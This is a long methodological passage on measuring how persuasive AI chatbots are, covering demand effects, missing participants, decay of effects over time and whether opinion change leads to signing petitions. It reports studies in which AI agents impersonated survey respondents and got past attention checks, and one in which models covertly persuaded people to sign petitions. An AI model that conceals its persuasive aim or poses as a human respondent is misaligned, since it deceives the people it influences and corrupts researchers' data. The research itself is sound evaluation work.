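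A chatbot may also bring back a social pressure that online surveys normally lack. In laboratory studies, demand effects come mainly from contact with the researchers, which an online questionnaire removes. But a participant might soften her answer out of politeness towards a chatbot that has been patient with her. One result from Chen and colleagues counts against this. They had the same chatbot introduce itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI. If politeness towards a person inflated the answers, the chatbot should have appeared more persuasive when it claimed to be human, but the estimated difference was 0.00 points on a five-point scale. This is useful evidence only if participants believed the introduction.

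A participant may also recognize which view the chatbot is arguing for without knowing what result the researchers want. She may suspect that they hope to see people resist the chatbot, or she may dislike being pushed and refuse to change her answer. Demand effects could therefore make a model look less persuasive than it is.

Comparing models helps limit how much of the measured change could come from obliging answers. In the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model, moved opinions by about 6 points, roughly half as much as the newer GPT-4o. Participants in both groups faced a chatbot that openly argued for one side. If obliging answers added the same amount to every model's effect, they can't explain the gap between the two models, and they added at most about 6 points unless the small model's arguments pushed people the other way.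 But a better debater might make its goal clearer or give people a better excuse to agree, and then obliging answers would account for some of the gap.

### Ways to reduce or measure demand effects

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from a review of the evidence that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Not every standard precaution suits a chatbot that argues openly, however.

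**Neutral framing** means describing a study without revealing its hypothesis. Liu and colleagues told participants that they wanted "to examine human-AI interaction on specific topics", which doesn't suggest that anyone should change their mind. This keeps the hypothesis from biasing the first answers, but participants learn the chatbot's position as soon as it starts arguing. Before the final questions, researchers can remind participants that there are no right answers. They can also say that payment doesn't depend on the answers, since paid survey takers may worry that researchers will reject their work.

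**Unrelated questions** can hide which answer the researchers care about. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment on racial attitudes in which participants were told that the study was about "people and places in the news" and were asked about other subjects too. After nine minutes on the congestion charge, participants will still notice a question about it, but questions on related issues are less obvious. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for reduced college tuition, and also asked participants about government help with college costs and about other benefits. Support rose on all three questions, so participants who were only being obliging would have had to extend the chatbot's argument to policies it hadn't been told to promote.

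When respondents try to stay consistent with their first answers, the measured change in opinion shrinks, and putting unrelated questions between the first and second askings seems to do little to prevent this. Jordan and colleagues varied the amount of material in between, from nothing to about twenty short items, and found that it hardly mattered.

**Incentives** can make an obliging answer cost the respondent money. Researchers can pay for correct answers to factual questions. Mummolo and Peterson cite an experiment in which small bonuses halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, presumably because some people had been giving answers that favored their party over ones they believed. Questions about attitudes have no correct answer to reward, but researchers can ask people to give up real money for a cause, as Donati and Song did with their lottery.

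**Deliberate demand manipulations** measure the bias instead of trying to prevent it. After the chat, but before the final question, researchers tell a random third of each group that they expect higher support for the charge, tell another third that they expect lower support, and tell the rest nothing. The results might look like this:

| What participants hear | Average after the persuasive chat | Average in the control group |
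|---|---|---|
| "We expect higher support" | 54 | 46 |
| Nothing | 53 | 45 |
| "We expect lower support" | 51 | 44 |

The ordinary estimate is 53 − 45 = 8 points. The lower bound is based on the assumption that demand pushed the chat group's answers up and the control group's down. Comparing the chat group that heard "lower" with the control group that heard "higher" gives 51 − 46 = 5 points, so the chatbot persuaded people even on this least favourable assumption. The opposite comparison gives an upper bound of 54 − 44 = 10 points.

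These bounds hold only if the deliberate hint is at least as strong as the one participants already had. A single sentence from the researchers may well be a weaker hint than a long argument from a chatbot, so evaluators would need a forceful one, perhaps with a bonus, and should check that participants noticed it.

Politeness towards a chatbot should affect survey answers less a month after the conversation, particularly if the follow-up survey covers many subjects and doesn't mention the earlier study. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, which is hard to attribute to momentary politeness. The part that disappeared needn't have been politeness either, because genuine changes of opinion also fade.

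## How do missing people distort the result?

A survey's average can be wrong because of the people who didn't answer, even when everyone who did was sincere. Evaluations of persuasion also have missing people, because most people never join the study, some join and then quit, and most who see a post on social media don't react to it.

People who never join a study don't bias the comparison between its groups. Researchers assign people to groups after they join, so the chatbot and control groups still differ only by chance. The result is valid for the participants, although it may not generalise to anyone else. Quitting after assignment does more damage because the chatbot may make some people quit while similar people in the control group stay, so the groups are no longer comparable.

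A platform has complete data on likes because it knows how many people saw a post without liking it. It does not know what those silent viewers think, so researchers cannot safely assume that the people who reacted represent the whole audience. Comparing the comments under two versions of a post is also unsafe, even if researchers randomly assigned viewers to each version, because each version may have prompted different kinds of people to comment.

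Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) shows how much the first two gaps can differ in size. Pew, an American polling organisation, invited 5,854 members of its survey panel to answer questions in February 2026. Of these, 87% responded, and fewer than 1% of those who started gave up partway. But most of the people Pew had asked to join the panel had declined or later dropped out. The response rate was 3% when they were included.

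### Nonresponse bias

Suppose a city surveys its residents about the congestion charge and 30% reply. Their average support is 60 out of 100, and the other 70% would have averaged 50. The true average is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53, so the survey is 7 points too high. In general,

nonresponse bias = share missing × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average).

A higher response rate is sure to reduce the bias only if the gap between the average scores of respondents and non-respondents doesn't grow. If 70% of residents reply to a second survey and average 60, but the rest ignore it because they hate the charge and would have averaged 30, the bias is 0.3 × (60 − 30) = 9 points.

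*The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Groves and Peytcheva, combined 59 studies that had some information about the people who didn't respond. In these studies, a survey's response rate was a poor guide to its bias. Bias varied a great deal between questions in the same survey, as one would expect from the formula, because the difference between respondents and nonrespondents depends on the question.

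The same formula applies to persuasive effects if we replace opinions with effects. Participants might like the congestion charge much more than other residents do, but if a chatbot would shift both groups' opinions by the same amount, nonresponse doesn't bias the estimated effect. If the chatbot instead moves participants by 8 points and would move everyone else by 4, and 97% of people are missing, the study overstates the average effect by 0.97 × (8 − 4) ≈ 3.9 points.

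### When a quarter of a million people are not enough

A bigger sample doesn't fix the bias caused by missing people. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points.

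Bradley and colleagues split the error of such an estimate into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. ρ is the correlation between whether people respond and what their answer would be, such as whether they are vaccinated. With about 255 million adults and 250,000 respondents, the square root is about 32. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, σ is 0.5. A correlation of only 0.01 therefore produces an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

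A biased survey can also get trends and rankings wrong. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the trend. Its ranking of states by vaccination rate barely agreed with the official one in March, with a rank correlation of 0.31, though this rose to 0.78 in May. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a similar case in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700.

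### The silent majority of viewers

Engagement counts leave out a far larger share of people than most surveys do. The Facebook ad described earlier got one like for every 889 times it was shown. If each showing reached a different person, the likes came from about 0.1% of the audience, and the bias is nearly the full difference between people who liked the ad and people who didn't. If support for a cause averages 85 among those who liked the ad and 45 among those who didn't, treating the likes as a poll of the audience overestimates average support by about 40 points. With ten times as many viewers and ten times as many likes, the error would be the same.

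The likes on different posts may also come from the same people. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), Pew found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. If likes are even half as concentrated as tweets, a model's popularity across a hundred posts may reflect the tastes of a small group of heavy users. If fifty people each like twenty posts, an evaluator who sees only the total of a thousand likes might mistake them for a thousand people.

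### People who quit

*Attrition* is the loss of people after researchers have assigned them to a group. The deleted posts in the Zurich experiment are one example, and participants who skip a follow-up survey are another. Suppose researchers assign 500 people to a chatbot, 400 finish, and the average effect on those 400 is 10 points. The effect on all 500 depends on what happened to the 100 who left:

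| What happened to the 100 who left | Average effect on all 500 |
|---|---|
| They moved 10 points towards the chatbot's position | (400 × 10 + 100 × 10) ÷ 500 = 10 |
| They did not move | (400 × 10 + 100 × 0) ÷ 500 = 8 |
| They moved 10 points away from it | (400 × 10 − 100 × 10) ÷ 500 = 6 |

Irritation could have shifted some people's views away from the chatbot's position before they closed the window, so we can't assume that the views of those who left stayed the same.

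Excluding people who quit can also rank chatbots in the wrong order. Suppose two chatbots are each assigned 500 people, half of them open to persuasion and half resistant. A courteous chatbot moves the open half by 12 points and the resistant half by 4, and everybody finishes, so its average effect is 8 points. An irritating chatbot also moves the open half by 12 points but doesn't move the resistant half, and 200 of the resistant people quit. Its average effect is (250 × 12) ÷ 300 = 10 points among the 300 who finish, but only 6 points among everyone assigned to it. The irritating chatbot looks better because most of the people it couldn't persuade quit. A boring chatbot could benefit in the same way if only people who already find its argument interesting finish.

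This calculation treats the effect on the people who finish as known, but researchers have to estimate it from a control group, and that estimate can also be wrong. Suppose a chatbot persuades nobody, and the control group and chatbot group, each with 500 people, would both average 45 if everyone stayed. Nobody leaves the control group, but the chatbot group's 100 firmest opponents, who average 5, quit as soon as the chatbot starts arguing. The remaining 400 average 55, so comparing the people who finished in each group gives an effect of 10 points, all of it due to attrition.

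### Lee bounds

The economist David Lee proposed a way to limit the damage in 2009, for studies of how job training affects wages. It starts from the fact that the control group must contain people who would have quit if they had been assigned to the chatbot. Researchers can't tell who they are, but they can estimate how many there are. If 20% leave the chatbot group and nobody leaves the control group, about 100 of the 500 people in the control group are of this kind. Researchers can therefore remove 100 people from the control group in the two most extreme ways and see how much the result changes. In the example, the chatbot group's finishers average 55:

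| Control group | Average | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 45 | 10 |
| Without the 100 lowest answers | 55 | 0 |
| Without the 100 highest answers | 35 | 20 |

The bounds of 0 and 20 apply to people who would have finished in either group, so they don't cover the 100 who left. They are also valid only if the chatbot never keeps anyone in the study who would have quit the control group. If the control group watches a dull video, some people may quit who would have stayed for a lively argument with the chatbot, and the true effect could then lie outside the bounds.

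Bounds this wide aren't much use, but researchers can narrow them by asking for people's opinions beforehand and trimming the control group by how much each person's answer changed instead of by the final answer. If those changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the estimated effect is still 10 points, the bounds become roughly 6.5 and 13.5. Researchers can also use the first answers to check whether the people who quit were mostly opponents.

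It is better still to keep people in the study by letting those who stop chatting go straight to the final questions. The average then includes people whom the chatbot bored. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to this by paying participants even if they stopped early. Researchers should also remove careless participants before assigning anyone to a group. Donati and Song left 24% of their survey participants out of the analysis, and that total alone doesn't show whether hostile comments drove away different people than friendly ones did.

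### Who takes paid surveys?

Many AI persuasion studies recruit from websites that pay people to answer questions, and some people on these sites do so constantly. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the records of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The workers had made 712,930 submissions in a little over three years, an average of about 1,750 each. Members of Pew's panel, by comparison, take fewer than two surveys a month. Experienced participants tend to react less to experimental treatments, so a study of such workers might understate how persuasive a model is.

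They are also used to chatbots. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, Sehgal and colleagues found that 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Regular users may trust chatbots more than other people do, or may have learned to discount what chatbots tell them, so it isn't clear which way this would bias an estimate.

Some participants don't read the questions. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 11,114 Americans who had signed up for paid surveys. It included questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station. One in ten said they had, and 18% said yes to at least one of these questions. If careless participants are spread evenly between the groups and their answers don't shift, they shrink the measured effect but don't create a false one. If they made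 up 18% of the sample, a 10-point effect on everyone else would be measured as 8.2 points.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Since 2025, researchers have also had to consider whether a participant is a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to complete online surveys. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, and its answers fitted the age, education and politics of the person it was pretending to be. In one experiment, it usually guessed the hypothesis, and its answers supported that hypothesis more strongly than people's did.

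AI agents that answer in place of people could distort a persuasion study more than careless participants do, because they would produce a demand effect. An agent that infers that the chatbot is supposed to be persuasive might report a large change of opinion, and the evaluation would then partly measure how one model responds to another. If people move by 8 points and agents by 30, a sample with 5% agents gives a measured effect of 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 30 = 9.1 points.

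Westwood showed that an agent can complete surveys but did not show that many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link it is given is much easier for an agent than joining a panel, building up a history there and avoiding detection for months. They say nobody has demonstrated the latter. One of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

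Estimates of how common agents are vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) reports on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as automated, but 1% or fewer on the other platforms. Most flagged respondents resembled old-fashioned scripted bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and made the detection tool, which correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check the tool. It might also miss agents designed to evade it.

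*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been careless humans, since people probably pay more attention when tested in person.

The disagreement matters much more for some studies than for others. If 1% of a sample are agents, they can add at most 1 point to an average effect on a 100-point scale, because none of them can move by more than 100 points. They couldn't explain an effect of 9 or 10 points, but they could if they made up 16% of the sample.

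People who answer with a chatbot's help are a separate problem. Sehgal and colleagues matched the 408 workers' ChatGPT histories to their submissions and found AI help in 1% of submissions, with no clear increase up to February 2026. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so the problem isn't limited to essay questions. Xu and Malkin (2026) estimated in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that fewer than 10% of respondents used a language model in a short survey on Prolific, but more than 80% did on Mechanical Turk.

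### Defences

Researchers have proposed several defences, but none is sufficient alone. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and telling participants not to use AI, after which they found no AI use in their Prolific sample. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse. Software for detecting AI-written text catches simple cases, but Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that it does little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole person. Patterns in those agents' behaviour across a survey still revealed some of them.

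Checking people's records across many studies may work better than checking single answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that 21 of their 408 workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, so those workers had little reason to stop. Westwood wants survey companies to disclose how they verify identities and how many surveys each person may take.

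The most reliable defence is to choose the participants instead of letting them volunteer. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy explains that Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people by post. Nobody can open several accounts, and each survey pays about $11. With fewer than two surveys a month, an AI agent would earn its owner around $22 a month. Recruiting by post costs much more than recruiting online, so an evaluator with a limited budget could run the main experiment on an ordinary platform and repeat part of it with a panel recruited by post, to see whether the effect is similar.

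## How much of the change is left weeks later?

A survey taken minutes after a conversation measures people's views while the arguments are fresh and before anyone has rebutted them. Over the following weeks, people forget some of the arguments and hear from the other side, so the immediate effect is usually larger than the lasting one.

Measuring only the immediate effect can also rank persuaders wrongly. Suppose one chatbot raises support for a congestion charge by 12 points and the effect halves every week, while another raises it by 6 points and the effect halves every eight weeks. After four weeks, the first chatbot's effect is 0.75 points and the second's is 4.2.

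Engagement counts don't measure how long a change of opinion lasts. If Tom likes a post about the charge in March and turns against the charge in April, the count still includes him unless he withdraws the like. A platform can chart when new likes arrive, but this only shows how long the post circulated. Deltas have the same limitation.

### Decay before chatbots

The effects of television ads on opinion can vanish within days. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) studied a 2006 race for governor. They randomised when television advertising started in each media market and how much ran, as part of a campaign worth about $2 million, and tracked opinion with brief telephone polls. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the ads had strong but short-lived effects on voting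 preferences. Gerber and colleagues found no remaining effect in the week after people saw the ads.

The effects of a conversation can last for months. Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied canvassers in Miami who talked to voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes to reduce prejudice against transgender people. A control group had a conversation about recycling. Of the 501 voters who came to the door, 429 answered a survey after three days and 385 answered one after three months. The conversations made voters' feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer on a "feeling thermometer", and the treatment group was more accepting than the control group in every survey up to three months.

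In the same study, the effect of a conversation outlasted that of an advertisement. After six weeks, the treatment group supported a law against discrimination 0.36 points more than the control group, on a scale from −3 to +3. Broockman and Kalla then showed everyone an ad attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them was still 0.40 points. By the three-month survey, the ad's effect had disappeared and the gap was 0.30 points.

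The question about the law showed no effect in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the six-week survey onwards. Anyone who ignored the new wording would conclude that the effect took six weeks to appear. To measure decay, researchers have to ask the same question each time.

Broockman and Kalla's results don't prove that conversation always has lasting effects or that text never does. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* reports that similar conversations about reducing the number of people in jail had clear effects after a week but limited ones after six months. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that opinion articles moved readers by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and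 that the effect lasted at least a month.

### A chatbot and a video after five weeks

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 Americans through Prolific for the first of two experiments on chatbots. Some participants discussed college tuition for illegal immigrants with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which typically took five turns and wrote about 260 words. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose this video because it had been very persuasive in earlier research.

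Five weeks later, 3,412 participants answered the same questions again. The table shows the effects, in points on the five-point index of support for immigrants, relative to the control group, which watched an unrelated video.

| | Immediately | After five weeks | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| Video of a human advocate | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |

Neither difference between the chatbot and the video is statistically significant. The chatbot persuaded people about as much as a strong human appeal did, and its effect faded at about the same rate.

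The increase in average support lasted somewhat better than the increase in the number of supporters, with 57% of the first and 45% of the second remaining after five weeks. According to the paper's appendix, the chatbot raised the share of people who supported reduced tuition by 15.5 percentage points immediately and by 6.9 points after five weeks. (The main text gives lower figures, of about 13 and 5 points.) People whom the chatbot had pushed just past the neutral midpoint may have slipped back across it while remaining more favourable than before, though the difference between the two percentages could also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues base their estimates of cost per persuaded voter on the five-week effect, which is the better choice for a campaign that needs support to last until election day.

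### From retention to half-life

If an effect loses the same proportion of its size every week, its decay is *exponential* and has a constant half-life, which is the time it takes to halve:

half-life = time elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ retention).

For the chatbot, this gives 5 × 0.693 ÷ 0.566 = 6.1 weeks.

That figure is imprecise because both effects have margins of error. If we treat the two estimates as independent, retention could be from about 38% to 76%, and the half-life from three and a half to twelve weeks.

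A bigger problem is that two surveys can't show whether decay is exponential. Perhaps 55% of the chatbot's effect is permanent and the rest halves every week. That would also leave about 56% after five weeks, but the two patterns have very different long-term consequences:

| Time since the conversation | Steady decay, half-life 6.1 weeks | Early drop, then a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 89% | 78% |
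| 5 weeks | 57% | 56% |
| 10 weeks | 32% | 55% |
| 26 weeks | 5% | 55% |

A third survey could help distinguish the two patterns, depending on when it was run. If it were as precise as the five-week survey, its standard error would be about 9% of the original effect. The patterns differ by only 11 percentage points after one week, which would be hard to detect. After ten weeks they differ by 23 points, or about two and a half standard errors.

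### Follow-ups of other chatbots

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in conversations about ten political issues, and 42% remained in conversations about a much wider set. If the effect decays exponentially, its half-life is about three weeks.

The longest follow-up so far suggests that persuasive effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and surveyed 2,782 participants again between five and ten months after the conversations. Among these participants, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable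 from zero.

The AI models thus retained about 14% of their effect. A constant half-life of three weeks would leave only about 1% after five months and almost nothing after ten, while a permanent plateau would leave 55%, so neither fits. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues, and the margin of error on the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3. The plan for the follow-up was also not preregistered. Even so, it would be a mistake to extrapolate a one-month half-life over a year, or to assume that whatever survives a month is permanent.

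### What "one third" means in the election study

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The immediate shift was about 3 points out of 100, and about 34% of it remained after 41 days, according to a referee's report on the draft, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* treats this result as evidence against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential.

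The 34% figure is a regression slope of 0.34. Lin and colleagues predicted each person's long-term change from their immediate change, adjusting for their initial opinion, to test whether the people who moved most right after the chat were also furthest from their starting point at the follow-up. This is different from dividing the later difference between the groups by the earlier one. They preferred the regression because it has more statistical power. An effect that shrinks to a third of its size takes nine times as many participants to detect in a comparison of groups.

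However, random noise in people's answers can produce a positive slope even if the chatbot persuades nobody. A voter whose real position is 40 may carelessly answer 46 before the chat, then 40 both right after it and a month later. She appears to have moved 6 points and stayed there. If nobody's opinion changes but their answers vary enough that any two rounds correlate at 0.9, the regression gives a slope of 0.9 ÷ (1 + 0.9) = 0.47. Lin and colleagues tested their method in simulations, but they treated the first two answers as exact. The problem is smaller if people repeat the same careless answer eight minutes later.

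Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. The best estimate is that 26% of the original effect on candidate preference remained at the follow-up, but this was not statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with none of it remaining. The chatbots still had a significant effect of about 3 percentage points on the share who said they would vote for Harris, but no detectable effect on the share for Trump.

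### Short follow-ups and small samples

Some 2026 studies report little or no decay after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, with 400 people, whether talking to an AI makes people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points both immediately and after 14 days. But the margin of error on the change between the two surveys was about 0.09 points, so half the effect could have disappeared. If the effect had a half-life of six weeks, 80% would remain after two weeks, which this study couldn't distinguish from no decay.

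*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a larger effect after two weeks than immediately, but the study had only about 50 participants, so the increase may well be noise. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested two chatbots, one arguing from moral duties and one from consequences. The shift towards duty-based judgements shrank significantly over two weeks, whereas the shift towards judging by consequences did not. Each group had only about 60 people, so this is weak evidence that the effect of one kind of argument lasts longer.

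None of these studies shows what happens when people keep talking to a chatbot. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which participants discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. Repeated conversations might maintain an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might tire of the arguments.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Topic | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
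| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 102% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates | 41 days | 26% (not significant) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policy issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

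How much of the change lasts probably depends on the topic. Voters already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris and kept hearing from both campaigns, which would tend to push them back towards their old views. Few people hear much about college tuition for immigrants in an ordinary month, so changes in their views on it may last longer. Changes in beliefs about specific facts may last longer still, because someone who learns why a claim is false may have little reason to return to it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) followed people for two months after chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories and reported a lasting reduction in belief.

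The information in a conversation could also affect how long its influence lasts. Psychologists have found that attitudes tend to last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effects did not fade faster than a human's, even though a model that sends long messages instantly may leave people less time to think of objections. Broockman and Kalla designed their conversations to make voters think actively, but say they can't be certain that this is why the effects lasted. A direct test would randomise how much information the chatbot provides and then survey everyone again months later.

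**The people who return** for a follow-up may differ from those who don't. About a third of Chen and colleagues' participants were missing after five weeks, from 32% of the control group to 36% of those who watched the teacher's video. If the chatbot's effect had disappeared among the missing third, about 37% of the overall effect would remain instead of 57%, and the gap between this study and the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would vanish. When Lin and colleagues similarly assumed that the 16% who didn't return had gone back to their original opinions, their slope fell from 0.34 to 0.25. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 follow-up calculates the immediate and later effects from the same conversations, which avoids one source of confusion.

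### What a follow-up can say about demand effects

A lasting effect is hard to attribute to politeness, particularly if participants don't connect the two surveys. Broockman and Kalla presented their surveys as a general university opinion poll, with a few relevant questions among dozens of others. They looked for signs of suspicion in the answers and found none. An effect measured after two weeks is less convincing than one measured after ten months, because people may still remember what the chatbot argued and repeat the answer they gave right after the conversation.

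A follow-up survey can't show how much of the immediate effect was genuine. Suppose a chatbot's effect is 10 points immediately and 4 points a month later. All 10 points may have been real persuasion, of which 40% lasted. Or 5 points may have come from people agreeing out of politeness and 5 from persuasion, of which 80% lasted. The survey results are the same in both cases, even though the chatbot is more persuasive in the first and its effects are more durable in the second.

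Researchers could narrow this down by hinting at the answer they want just before the first set of final questions. If the hint raises answers by 3 points that day and by nothing a month later, this kind of answering to please the researchers fades completely, and the 4 points that remain are probably persuasion. The 6 points that disappeared could still be either persuasion or answers given to please the researchers.

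## Do effects measured in a study carry over to behaviour and everyday life?

Opinion surveys record only what people say, even when researchers repeat them months later. A campaign usually wants people to act, such as by voting, donating or signing a petition, and it has to get their attention first. Experiments now show that a chatbot can change what paid participants do, but its influence may be far smaller in ordinary use, either because it persuades poorly there or because hardly anyone has such a conversation with it.

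### Real petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants spent about seven minutes talking to a model instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of mother pigs. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and pressed the final button.

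The persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. In the September experiment, participants could also give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4. The persuasive chat raised the average gift to the organisation by about 8p. It also led people to click a button slightly more often to raise money, but that result depends on a single petition about child poverty.

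The March experiment used strategies designed to get people to act, such as helping them plan when and how they would sign. These strategies probably don't explain the whole increase. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one of the prompts in both experiments. It told the model to give information about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2. Newer models or different petitions may explain that rise.

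### Do opinions and signatures move together?

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that models that change opinions more also get more people to act. Evaluators would need that link to assume that rankings from attitude surveys carry over to behaviour. The September experiment combined five models with three kinds of persuasive instruction. Across these 15 conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the March experiment, it was 0.18.

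Information seems to be part of the reason. In September, the conditions in which participants said they had learned more had larger effects on support (a correlation of 0.87) but not on signing (−0.15), and the March results were almost the same. Telling a model to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts, but it did not produce more signatures. In March, it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies, and the most successful, at 23.7 points, was a prompt that let the model combine all the others.

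Fifteen conditions are enough to establish a correlation as strong as 0.87, which has a margin of error from about 0.64 to 0.96, but too few to show that a correlation is zero. The margin of error for the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, and for the correlation of 0.18, which is based on only eight conditions, it runs from −0.60 to 0.79. Pooling the two experiments narrows the range to −0.37 to 0.51. The results therefore count against a close match between opinion and action, but a moderate one remains possible.

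Random error in the measured effects could also be hiding a correlation, as in Swayable's comparison of political videos. The September experiment had only about 430 people in each condition, so two equally effective conditions could easily differ by 3 points by chance. Random error was less of a problem in the March experiment. Its test for differences between the strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, where chance alone would give 7 on average, so roughly two-thirds of the variation in signing was probably real. But the choice of strategy made rather little difference to signing, where effects ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, compared with its large difference to support, where they ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

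The low correlation also can't be applied to individuals, because it concerns which conditions did best, just as O'Keefe's comparison of ratings concerned which messages did best. People whose support rose may well have been more likely to sign than people whose support didn't.

The result is still surprising, because the review of 317 earlier studies found that messages that had more effect on attitudes than others usually had more effect on behaviour too. One explanation is that the chatbots influenced two different groups of people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on opinions came mostly from people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who had.

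Suppose 100 people oppose a petition and 100 support it. A chatbot that gives people many facts wins over 10 opponents, who don't care enough to sign, and gets 15 supporters to sign. A chatbot that helps people plan wins over 2 opponents and gets 22 supporters to sign. The factual chatbot would score higher on an attitude survey, even though the planning chatbot produced more signatures. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would miss much of what the planning chatbot can do, because people who already support the petition can sign it without changing their opinion.

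### How a signature differs from a like

Signing a petition, like liking a post, is an action taken largely by people who already agreed. The main difference in these experiments is the control group. Its members chatted about recycling and could still sign the petition, so the researchers know how many people would have signed without persuasion. The total on a public petition page doesn't allow this comparison, so an evaluator who used it to score a model would make the same mistake as one who used likes.

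Signing a petition also commits a person to more than liking a post does. The signer gives a name and an email address and can expect messages from the organisation for some time. Some participants may sign to please the researchers, but they have more reason to refuse than they do when moving a survey slider. Finally, the signature is what the campaign wanted, because the organisation can present it to the government whatever the signer was thinking. A like matters to a campaign mainly as a hint of something else, such as a changed opinion.

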